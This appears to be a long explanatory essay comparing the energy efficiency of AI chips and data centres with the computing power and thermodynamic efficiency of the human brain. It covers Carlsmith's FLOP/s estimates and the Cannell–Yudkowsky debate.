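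Batching spreads the energy of loading the model across many requests. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) models the energy per token as (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy for loading the model and m is the extra energy for each request. Larger batches reduce k/b but make every user wait longer for the next token. At 8 bits, Rubin must do about 900 operations on each byte it fetches before its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

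Chatbots may fall well short of 1e12 FLOP per joule. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that a short reply from a free chatbot takes around 1e14 operations and 0.6 watt-hours (2,160 joules), or about 5e10 FLOP per joule. The energy figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the efficiency of running it must be higher. Even so, 1e12 still looks like a figure for busy, well-managed hardware.

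Data centres also leave some of their power unused, because operators reserve enough for every rack to run at full power and the racks rarely all do so at once. NVIDIA says that software that redistributes the unused power, together with warmer cooling water, can let the same power supply support up to 40 per cent more chips. Its plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, which leaves 2.5 kilowatts per chip for everything, including cooling. A rack at its highest setting needs 3.15 kilowatts per chip, so the chips could not all run at full power at the same time.

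All of these losses leave room for improvement without better transistors. In early tests that Ibarra and colleagues analyse, Rubin produced nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra at ordinary speeds, and about four times as many when each user received 200 tokens a second. Its peak 4-bit efficiency is only 1.4 times as high. Much of the difference probably comes from its memory, which supplies data 2.8 times as fast. (The tenfold gain that NVIDIA advertises is over Blackwell with its 2025 software.)

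The 5,000-fold gap is the product of two smaller gaps. Rubin's peak at 4 bits is 15 times the working figure, and the central CMOS estimate is about 310 times Rubin's peak.

### Routes past the estimate

Ho and colleagues' limit applies to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from arithmetic and erase bits as they compute. A machine that didn't meet one of these conditions could exceed the limit. Reversible computing is one possibility, and engineers are working on several others.

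Stacking chips in layers shortens the wires between them. AMD already does this in its AI chips, and NVIDIA plans to do it in Feynman, the generation after Rubin. But the layers are still CMOS, so stacking mainly helps real systems get closer to the limit. It also makes the chips harder to cool.

Computing inside the memory would avoid most data movement. The nearest commercial product is the Groq 3, a chip NVIDIA sells alongside Rubin, which holds the model in fast on-chip memory but still does its arithmetic in separate digital circuits. NVIDIA projects up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt for very large models when the two work together. Each Groq chip holds only about 500 megabytes, according to the trade site Hashrate Index, so a model with a trillion 4-bit parameters would fill about 1,000 of them. More radical designs store each parameter as the electrical resistance of a tiny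 component and multiply by passing a current through it. These designs usually must convert signals between analogue and digital form, which uses energy, and Olin-Ammentorp lists avoiding those conversions as a problem for future research.

So far, optics has succeeded at carrying data. NVIDIA's newest network switch has optical components built into the same package as the chip, and Hashrate Index reports a claim that this makes the network five times as power-efficient. The effect on the whole data centre is much smaller because, by Epoch AI's figures, everything outside the servers uses about 12 per cent of the computing equipment's power. Even a network that used no energy could not save more than that. Doing the arithmetic with light could save more in theory, but no AI developer relies on it.

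Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and can switch using very little energy. They usually work at about 4 kelvin, and cooling them takes so much energy that a superconducting chip has to be at least 75 times as efficient as a CMOS chip to match its total energy use. No superconducting computer runs large AI models today.

No complete computer built with any of these approaches has come close to 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule. The approaches are reasons to think the CMOS limit may not be final, but a forecast for the next ten years should not depend on them.

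### How long the remaining room would last

The central estimate leaves room for energy efficiency to improve on Rubin's peak by a factor of about 310 at 4 bits, 155 at 8 bits and 170 at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that efficiency doubles about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40 per cent a year in 2026. At that rate, chips would reach the estimated limit in 15 to 17 years, in the early 2040s. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, which moves the date by about five years either way.

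Projecting from the recent rate may be too optimistic. Between the H100 of 2022 and Rubin, 8-bit efficiency rose by about 28 per cent a year, close to the longer trend that Ho and colleagues cite for 32-bit arithmetic, a doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, the 8-bit figure would increase from 15 years to about 20. If chip design stopped improving, leaving only the 2.5-fold gain per decade that Dally attributes to manufacturing, the figure would be about 55 years.

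AI developers can get more computing without waiting for better chips by building larger data centres. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of about 2.3 times a year, compared with 1.4 times for efficiency.

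## How much computing does a human brain do?

A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so researchers ask how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. The main survey of the evidence is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. The working figure of 1e15 FLOP/s and its range of 1e13 to 1e17 come from this survey.

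The comparison covers cognitive tasks, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. Only inputs and outputs count, so the computer doesn't have to be conscious.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to junctions called synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The basic estimate multiplies three numbers:

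FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 3e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP for each of those spikes | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e15 | 1e17 |

The low and high values are Carlsmith's, and the middle column takes the midpoint of each on a logarithmic scale.

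Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire 10 to 100 times a second, which gives a higher total. Carlsmith uses a lower rate, mainly because of how much energy spikes use. Lennie (2003), whom Carlsmith cites, calculated that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has enough energy for its neurons to fire an average of only 0.16 times a second. An average of 1.8 times a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

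One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike just adds a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse, to the voltage of the next neuron. The arithmetic doesn't need to be very precise. Bartol and colleagues (2015) found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, or about 26 distinguishable levels, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would do. The high value of 100 FLOP leaves room for more complicated effects. For example, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to track how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds.

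The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The simplest rule, checked every 10 milliseconds, takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A popular model by Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many known firing patterns using 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, which simulates the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about 1e17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider it more than necessary.

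The table's lowest and highest totals occur only if all three numbers are low or all three are high. If each number varied independently and evenly on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the combinations would give a total within a factor of five of 1e15. However, Carlsmith describes the low and high values as neither principled nor fully independent. The calculation also assumes that counting spikes is the right approach, and most of the uncertainty is about that assumption.

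### What could raise the estimate

The count assumes that a synapse needs no computing between spikes. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, this takes 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second, and each update may take more than one FLOP.

Dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, may do some computing of their own. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding each one takes one FLOP, and deciding whether to fire takes ten, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs first pass through ten branches, each of which makes its own ten-FLOP decision about 100 of them, the total rises to only 1,120. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, argued that the dendrites' tree shape limits the extra computing in general, because a tree can't have more branches than inputs.

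This argument is weaker when the model counts only spikes. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. Updating 100 branches every millisecond at ten FLOP each would take 1,000 FLOP per millisecond. Across the whole brain, these branch updates would take 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained artificial neural networks to predict the behaviour of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith calculates takes about 2e10 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain with 100 billion neurons would need 2e21 FLOP/s. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that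 receptor.

Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. The network had to predict the neuron's voltage and the timing of individual spikes very precisely, and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. A system can also be hard to predict without being able to do much useful computing. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, in which researchers would try to teach a single living neuron a task that the network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure.

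Learning changes the strength of synapses and the way neurons respond. Carlsmith estimates that learning takes from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which keeps the total within the same range. New synapses grow too rarely to add much computing. In artificial networks, the standard learning method roughly doubles the computing for each example, because it makes a backward pass as well as a forward one. Nobody knows which method the brain uses, and Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses.

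Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, may add to the total too. In zebrafish, some glia accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working and then trigger a change of behaviour. The brain has roughly as many glia as neurons (scientists used to think it had ten times as many), so glia would only about double the total even if each took as much computing as a neuron. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

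Reproducing a brain's internal workings could take far more computing than matching its performance. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for emulating a human brain at different levels of detail, ranging from 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons to 1e25 FLOP/s for a model that includes the brain's metabolism. A machine that only had to match the brain's performance could leave out any detail that didn't affect it.

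### What could lower it

Modelling every neuron may be unnecessary. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that about ten variables can describe most of their joint activity. A digital computer has little noise to average out, so it might need to model only those variables.

The mechanistic method also gives far too high an answer when applied to a computer chip. NVIDIA's V100, an AI chip released in 2017, has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2e19 FLOP/s. The V100 performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Brains aren't built like chips, but an estimate based on counting synapses could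 be too high for the same reason.

Evolution was also limited to slow, unreliable cells and a small genome, and it could not redesign the brain from scratch. Engineers face none of these constraints, so they may find ways to do the same work with less computing.

People can also lose parts of the brain and keep many abilities. The cerebellum contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, yet some people born without one have reportedly had only mild intellectual problems. This lowers the estimate less than the neuron count suggests, because the cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy. Some tasks, perhaps including performing surgery, probably depend on it.

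Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one, but notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary.

### Three other methods

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that first processes images. He assumed that each of the retina's million output fibres carries a signal about edges or motion ten times a second, and that each signal takes 100 calculations to produce, which makes 1e9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. This gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations a second for the whole brain.

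Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina performs other computations, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output use about 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith considers these figures weak evidence for a higher estimate, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

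The same method can use the visual cortex, the region that interprets what the eyes see. An efficient image classifier takes about 1e9 FLOP per image, so handling ten images a second, about as many as a person can recognise, takes 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case makes three assumptions:

1. Matching human vision fully would take 100 times as much computing, or 1e12 FLOP/s.
2. The task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons.
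3. The whole brain therefore has 1,000 to 10,000 times the capacity that the task uses, which gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

With other assumptions, the result ranges from 1e13 to 3e17. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up" and doubts that the second one has a definite value. He compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

The limit method applies the Landauer limit to the brain's power use of 20 watts. At body temperature, that can power at most 7e21 bit erasures a second. If each 8-bit operation takes eight erasures, the brain can do at most about 1e21 FLOP/s.

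This ceiling applies to a computer that works with ordinary FLOP, and the brain might work in a way that erases fewer bits. Most of the support for applying it to the brain comes from evidence that neurons are wasteful. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, its main fuel, for anything as useful as a FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2e20 of these molecules a second, so it would do the equivalent of less than 2e19 FLOP/s.

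The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 1e11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over long distances. An NVIDIA V100 GPU moves 1e12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3e11 to other chips. If evolution balanced communication and computing about as well as NVIDIA's engineers did, the brain performs no more than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s. Comparing memory instead gives a higher estimate, because storing one byte for every synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s.

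Carlsmith also reports a different version from AI Impacts, which treats the brain as a network and compares how many connections signals cross each second in the brain and in supercomputers. The supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP for each crossing, which implies 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate in detail and gives them little weight.

### How firm is the figure?

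Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that it is less than 10 per cent likely that more than 1e21 is needed. Carlsmith's estimation methods share some assumptions, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may favour lower figures than the field as a whole.

Experts disagree in large part because they place the burden of proof differently. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that the brain needs anything more. Others start with the full complexity of a living cell and ask for evidence that a model can safely leave any of it out. Neuroscientists can't yet settle the matter. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists had mapped their connections by 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm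 in a wide range of situations.

Sharma adopts a central figure of 1e16 FLOP/s, with a range of 1e15 to 1e17. Sharma gets the low end by counting only the spikes that cross synapses, and a higher figure by adding dendrites, glia and slower chemical signals. Carlsmith considers the same processes but thinks a computer could probably capture them with little computation. Using Sharma's central figure instead of the 1e15 FLOP/s used here cuts every count of brain-equivalents by a factor of ten. If the world's entire energy supply in 2024, about 2e13 watts, ran AI hardware at 1e12 FLOP per joule, it would support 2 billion brain-equivalents by Sharma's figure and 20 billion by the one used here.

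### A lifetime of learning

The same rate gives an estimate of how much computing a person uses to learn. Thirty years is about 1e9 seconds, so

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP.

Across the full range of estimates for the brain, the total over 30 years is between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP. Counting only 18 years lowers the central figure from about 1e24 to about 6e23 FLOP, a small change compared with the width of that range. A 100-megawatt data centre at 1e12 FLOP per joule could perform 1e24 FLOP in less than three hours, and training GPT-4 took more than ten times that much computation.

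The lifetime figure leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has an overall structure, instincts and ways of learning that evolved through trial and error over hundreds of millions of years. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold less than a gigabyte, while recording the strength of 1e14 synapses at 4.7 bits each would take about 60,000 gigabytes. The genome therefore can't specify most of a brain's fine detail, which has to come from growth and experience. But finding even a short set of instructions can take a lot of computing. If AI developers have to repeat much of evolution's search, the total could be far above 1e24 FLOP.

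The figure also assumes a learner as efficient as a person. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. A person would have to play about 170 games a day for 80 years to match that. People also learn from teachers and books, and the figure excludes the thinking that earlier generations did to work out that knowledge. AI models get much of the same help from their training data.

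### What the brain proves

The human brain runs on 20 watts, so no law of physics requires more power than that for general intelligence. If a computer can do the same work with 1e15 FLOP/s, then no more than that is necessary in principle.

The 20-watt figure is more certain than the 1e15 FLOP/s figure, because it was measured rather than estimated. If an argument depends on a safe upper figure, 1e17 FLOP/s is a better choice, or even 1e21 to match Carlsmith's 90 per cent confidence. At 1e21 FLOP/s, 2026 hardware would need a gigawatt to match one person.

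The brain's computing is enough for the tasks people can do, but it may exceed the minimum needed. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when only one bridge exists. Counting the bricks in that bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the existing bridge is made of steel, the builder must also work out how many bricks would do the same job, and converting neurons into FLOP is a similar problem. For some tasks, the minimum is clearly much lower than what the brain uses. Multiplying two long numbers in the head uses a great many neurons, while a computer does it in one operation. Christiano, however, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its capacity. If so, a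 machine that could do everything a person can would need nearly as much computing as the brain.

A single H100 may already do enough arithmetic to match a person, although its main memory could not hold even one byte for each synapse. But engineers would still need to know which operations the software should perform, and they can't learn that just from the fact that the brain exists.

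## Is the brain itself close to the physical limit?

The brain runs on 20 watts, but a machine might be able to do the same work on far less. Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that it could, because the brain's computing is "something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit". To send a spike, a neuron lets ions (charged atoms) flow through its membrane. It then has to pump thousands of them back across each stretch of dendrite and of axon, the neuron's output fibre, before that stretch can fire again. Yudkowsky contrasts this with the enzyme that makes ATP, which is over 1.5 billion years old, far older than any brain, and may be close to 100 per cent efficient.

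Ion pumping shows where the energy goes but doesn't give the figure of half a million. The working estimate for the brain gives a similar one. At 1e15 operations a second and 10 erased bits per operation, the brain's work requires erasing 1e16 bits a second. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3e-21 joules, so the minimum power is 30 microwatts. The brain uses 20 watts, about 670,000 times as much. The brain estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 7,000 to 70 million.

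Jacob Cannell thinks this comparison uses the wrong limit. His *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best a conventional computer of its size could do.

### Cannell's case

Cannell first argues that a reliable bit needs much more energy than the Landauer limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. (One eV is 1.6e-19 joules, the energy an electron gains from one volt.) By Cannell's figures, a bit held with 0.02 eV is wrong 49 per cent of the time, one held with 0.1 eV is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and one held with 1 eV is almost never wrong. Ordinary computers throw away all of a bit's energy when they erase it, so a fast, reliable computer uses about 1 eV per erasure, roughly 50 times the Landauer limit.

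A synapse also does more than flip a bit, because it in effect multiplies each incoming spike by its own strength. The amount of charge that flows represents the result. That charge is carried by separate ions that move partly at random. If about N ions cross, the number varies by about √N, so the synapse can represent only about √N distinct levels. Matching 8-bit precision means 256 levels, which takes about 65,000 ions, close to Cannell's figure of 100,000. Cannell notes that about this many ions cross the membrane in a typical synaptic transmission. At up to 0.1 eV per ion and 1e14 to 1e15 synaptic operations a second, the whole brain needs 0.1 to 1 watt for these multiplications.

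The last part concerns wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long and assumes that passing a bit from one tile to the next takes 0.1 to 1 eV. The upper figure comes to roughly 1e-19 joules per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules), which is similar to what real chip wires use. The brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, or 1e18 nanometres, and Cannell assumes that they carry 10 bits a second on average:

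1e18 nm × 10 bits/s × 1e-19 J = 1 watt.

Wiring and synapses together therefore need up to about 2 watts, while Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts. A smaller brain would have shorter wires and need less power, so Cannell accepts that the brain may be a few orders of magnitude from the limit if the computer can be any size.

### Does a reliable bit cost 50 times the limit?

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, answered each part of this case. On reliability, DaemonicSigil argued that a machine can recover most of a bit's energy when it erases the bit. A high energy barrier protects the bit from random flips while it is needed. After that, flips do no harm, so the machine can lower the barrier before erasing the bit.

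A follow-up post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, simulates this with a particle that can sit in any of four states in a row. The two outer states represent 0 and 1, and the two middle states start at high energy and form the wall. The procedure slowly lowers the middle states and raises the outer ones until the particle is in the middle, where no wall divides the two sides. It then slowly raises one middle state, which leaves the particle in the other. An erasure takes about 0.81 kT on average and fails once in 1e15 attempts. Landauer's method, which pushes the particle over the wall without lowering it, takes about 20 kT in the same simulation.

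Cannell objected that an average over many erasures does not show how reliably one particular bit can be erased, and that moving the wall is itself an operation on other bits. DaemonicSigil replied that only the energy is an average, while the failure rate applies to each erasure. The wall also moves the same way each time, so its movement carries no information to erase.

DaemonicSigil is right about the physics. Jun and colleagues also lowered the ridge first, and the work required approached the Landauer limit as they slowed the cycle. Cannell also wrote that reaching the bare limit takes nearly infinite time, but Barros and colleagues came fairly close to it in milliseconds. TU Delft's *Challenging the physical limits of a computation* describes an experiment that stored a bit in a single magnetic molecule. The experimenters sped up the erasure and still stayed close to the limit.

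Cannell is right about the computers people actually build. In a comment under the follow-up post, Michael Frank, a reversible-computing researcher whose work both sides cite, explained that his figure of about 1 eV describes conventional designs, which discard the signal's energy. Methods that discard less of it can in theory get closer to the limit, but they generally take longer. Most analyses of these methods also leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial.

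### What does a synapse have to do?

No law of physics requires a machine to use many ions to multiply. DaemonicSigil points out that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits. Erasing 16 bits takes at least 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analogue multiplication. If the brain needs some randomness to work well, that need doesn't rule out a more efficient machine either, because taking in random bits from warm surroundings yields energy.

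But a conventional chip could not get near 0.32 eV. The 8-bit multipliers described earlier have between 33 and 384 logic gates. If each gate uses 1 eV and the wires raise the total tenfold, as Cannell assumes, one multiplication takes roughly 300 to 4,000 eV. That is less than the analogue figure by a factor of 20 at most. Cannell also expects digital circuits to overtake analogue ones at around 8 bits.

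The choice of 8 bits matters because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of ions. At the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues measured, a synapse would need about 700 ions, a hundredth of the number for 8 bits. Cannell replies that synapses vary in size and that the largest and most precise ones account for most of the energy. Artificial networks also seem to need 5 to 8 bits per parameter while learning. These arguments are reasonable but don't support an estimate as tight as a factor of ten.

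Yudkowsky joined the dispute in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 LessWrong thread. To pass on one spike, a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules and then has to reabsorb them. Thousands of ions also cross the membrane, and the cell pumps them back out. Each of these steps is irreversible, and Yudkowsky could not see how such a system could be within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores its strength and adjusts it as the brain learns, and that a digital circuit doing all of this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. Yudkowsky replied that this does not explain why these functions need so many molecules.

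Another participant in the thread questioned whether the brain's work consists of these operations. Simulating a box of gas might take 1e15 FLOP/s, but nobody would say that the gas performs 1e15 FLOP/s. Similarly, Cannell's figures may limit a machine that imitates the brain synapse by synapse, but not one that reaches the same conclusions by another method. Cannell considers this a matter of software, separate from the efficiency of the hardware. But the minimum energy for thinking depends as much on how many operations it requires as on the energy each one uses, and the number of operations can't be derived from thermodynamics or chip engineering.

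### Do wires have a minimum cost?

Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving it. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy used to set it moving can be recovered when it stops. Cannell accepts that light and superconductors can carry signals with little loss, but he considers light's wavelength too large for the short connections inside a chip and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future.

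Cannell's minimum for ordinary metal wires turned out to be wrong as well. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* records a calculation by a participant called spxtr, using the published data for a commercial coaxial cable:

1. A one-watt signal enters 100 metres of cable, and 0.094 watts come out at the far end.
2. The cable therefore loses 0.906 watts as heat.
3. With ordinary thermal noise, it can carry about 160 billion bits a second.
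4. The loss is 0.906 / 1.6e11 = 5.7e-12 joules per bit, or about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

Cannell's lowest figure was 10 femtojoules, more than 150 times as much. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who also took part, explained that the tile model is wrong because the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises almost simultaneously from end to end. The wire therefore never holds a row of separate bits that it must copy and erase. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, concluded that the tile model "seems likely invalid".

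Cannell's figure of 100 femtojoules nevertheless matches real chips, because their wires must be charged to a working voltage. With the capacitance and voltage that Ho and colleagues give for present chips, charging a millimetre of wire takes 2e-13 farads × (0.7 volts)², or about 100 femtojoules. At the bottom of the ranges they consider for future chips, with a tenth of the capacitance and 0.1 volts, charging it takes only 0.2 femtojoules. The figure therefore describes current engineering, and engineers may be able to reduce it considerably.

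A different limit applies to how thin the brain's wires, called axons, can be. An axon carries a spike by opening channels in its membrane, and a channel sometimes opens by chance. Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated in 2005 that in an axon thinner than about 0.1 micrometres, one chance opening can set off a false spike. The brain's thinnest axons are close to this size, so they are about as thin as this mechanism allows. Metal wires have no such channels, and chips contain wires several times thinner than the thinnest axons.

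### Which machines does the claim cover?

Cannell replied to DaemonicSigil that the essay covers only conventional irreversible computers, which include all current chips and brains. Reversible machines might do better one day, but Cannell doubts they will be practical soon. A commenter complained that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" suggests a much stronger claim, and Cannell agreed that the phrase should have been "limits for conventional computation".

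Cannell also thinks that Yudkowsky was talking about conventional machines and was therefore wrong. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* cites as evidence that Yudkowsky blames the pumping of ions, which would be irrelevant in a comparison with an exotic reversible computer. But a figure of half a million doesn't depend on reversible logic. The calculation at the start of this section allows the machine to erase 10 bits in every operation and assumes only that each erasure takes the minimum energy. No ordinary chip can do that, but such a machine would depart much less from present designs than a computer that never erases anything. Yudkowsky's figure is reasonable as a distance from the Landauer limit, while Cannell's estimates the distance from a much lower ceiling on efficiency.

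Ho and colleagues' model offers a separate check on Cannell's estimate. Their central figure for the best possible CMOS chip, converted to 8-bit precision, is about 1.2e15 FLOP per joule. On 20 watts, such a chip would match the computation of about 23 brains, with a range of 0.2 to 2,300 because of uncertainty about the brain. A complete machine would do worse, since the model leaves out the long wires to memory. It is therefore plausible that the brain is "within a factor of ten or so" of the limit for conventional hardware, but the evidence is also consistent with the brain already beating the best possible chip or falling short of it by a factor of hundreds.

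Cannell seems to have underestimated how much chips could still improve. *Brain Efficiency* cites a study suggesting that processors at the end of Moore's law would be only about three times as energy-efficient as those of 2021. The energy efficiency of NVIDIA's chips at 8-bit precision has already risen by a factor of 2.6 since the H100 of 2022, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency could improve by another factor of about 155.

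The brain's size is also less of a constraint for engineers than for evolution. If every wire were a tenth as long, the wiring would need a tenth of the energy. Cannell calculated that a brain shrunk to a tenth of its radius at the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin, but the formula applies to an object with no coolant. When criticised, Cannell agreed that computers can use stronger cooling and said the point was not central. By Cannell's figures, the brain gives off 0.1 watts per square centimetre of surface and the shrunken version would give off 10, while an H100 chip gives off more than 80. Cooling the middle of a solid block is harder than cooling a flat chip, but coolant can flow through channels in the block, as blood does in the brain.

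### Where the brain's energy goes

Measurements of the brain's energy use support Cannell's emphasis on wiring. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) gives an energy budget for the human cortex in which computation takes 0.1 watts and sending signals over long distances takes 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. A machine with more efficient long-distance connections could therefore save a lot of energy even if its neurons were no more efficient than ours.

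The same budget doesn't support the view that neurons compute near the physical limit. Levy and Calvert calculate that even the 0.1 watts spent on computation is about 1e8 times the ideal minimum. By contrast, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the Landauer limit for the whole brain at 2.37 watts and its actual power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, only 1.26 times that limit, though the paper calls the limit a rough reference.

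The results differ so widely mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how much work is necessary. The second column below is calculated from each source's figures, at 3e-21 joules per erasure.

| Estimate | Erasures needed per second | Minimum power | Actual power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Calvert, cortical computation only | 3e11 | 1 nanowatt | 0.1 W | 1e8 |
| 1e15 FLOP/s with 10 erasures each | 1e16 | 30 microwatts | 20 W | 7e5 |
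| Yudkowsky | 1.3e16 | 40 microwatts | 20 W | 5e5 |
| *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* | 8e20 | 2.37 W | 3 W | 1.26 |

Levy and Calvert's figure is fewer than 20 bits a second for each of the cortex's roughly 20 billion neurons, which suggests that they count the information in a neuron's output rather than the operations at its thousands of synapses. The estimate of 1.26 treats every new stretch of a neuron's changing voltage as the erasure of the previous one, but a voltage trace contains a lot of detail that may not affect what the brain does. At 10 erasures per operation, 8e20 erasures a second would be 8e19 FLOP/s, far above Carlsmith's range, so this estimate is probably much too favourable to the brain.

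Experiments on insects give a more direct measurement. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, Laughlin and colleagues found that a blowfly's visual system uses about 5e-14 joules per bit of visual information, or about 17 million times the Landauer limit. (The review equates this with 10,000 molecules of ATP, but at about 1e-19 joules each, those would supply only 1e-15 joules, which is still more than 300,000 times the limit.) Other cells and species will differ, but this result is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to the view that the brain is at the physical limit.

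### Brain and chip, operation by operation

Chips are now nearly as energy-efficient at arithmetic as the brain is at synaptic operations. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs between 3.5e12 and 3.5e13 synaptic operations per joule, based on a power use of 20 watts, an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in the 2025 comparison fell below the bottom of that range, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed it.

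A synaptic operation corresponds to a multiplication and an addition, which chipmakers count as two operations. On this basis, NVIDIA's Rubin has a peak efficiency of 3.8e12 synaptic operations per joule at 8 bits, just inside the low end of the brain's range. Whole data centres, at the working figure of 1e12 FLOP per joule, perform only 5e11 synaptic operations per joule, so the brain is 7 to 70 times as efficient as they are.

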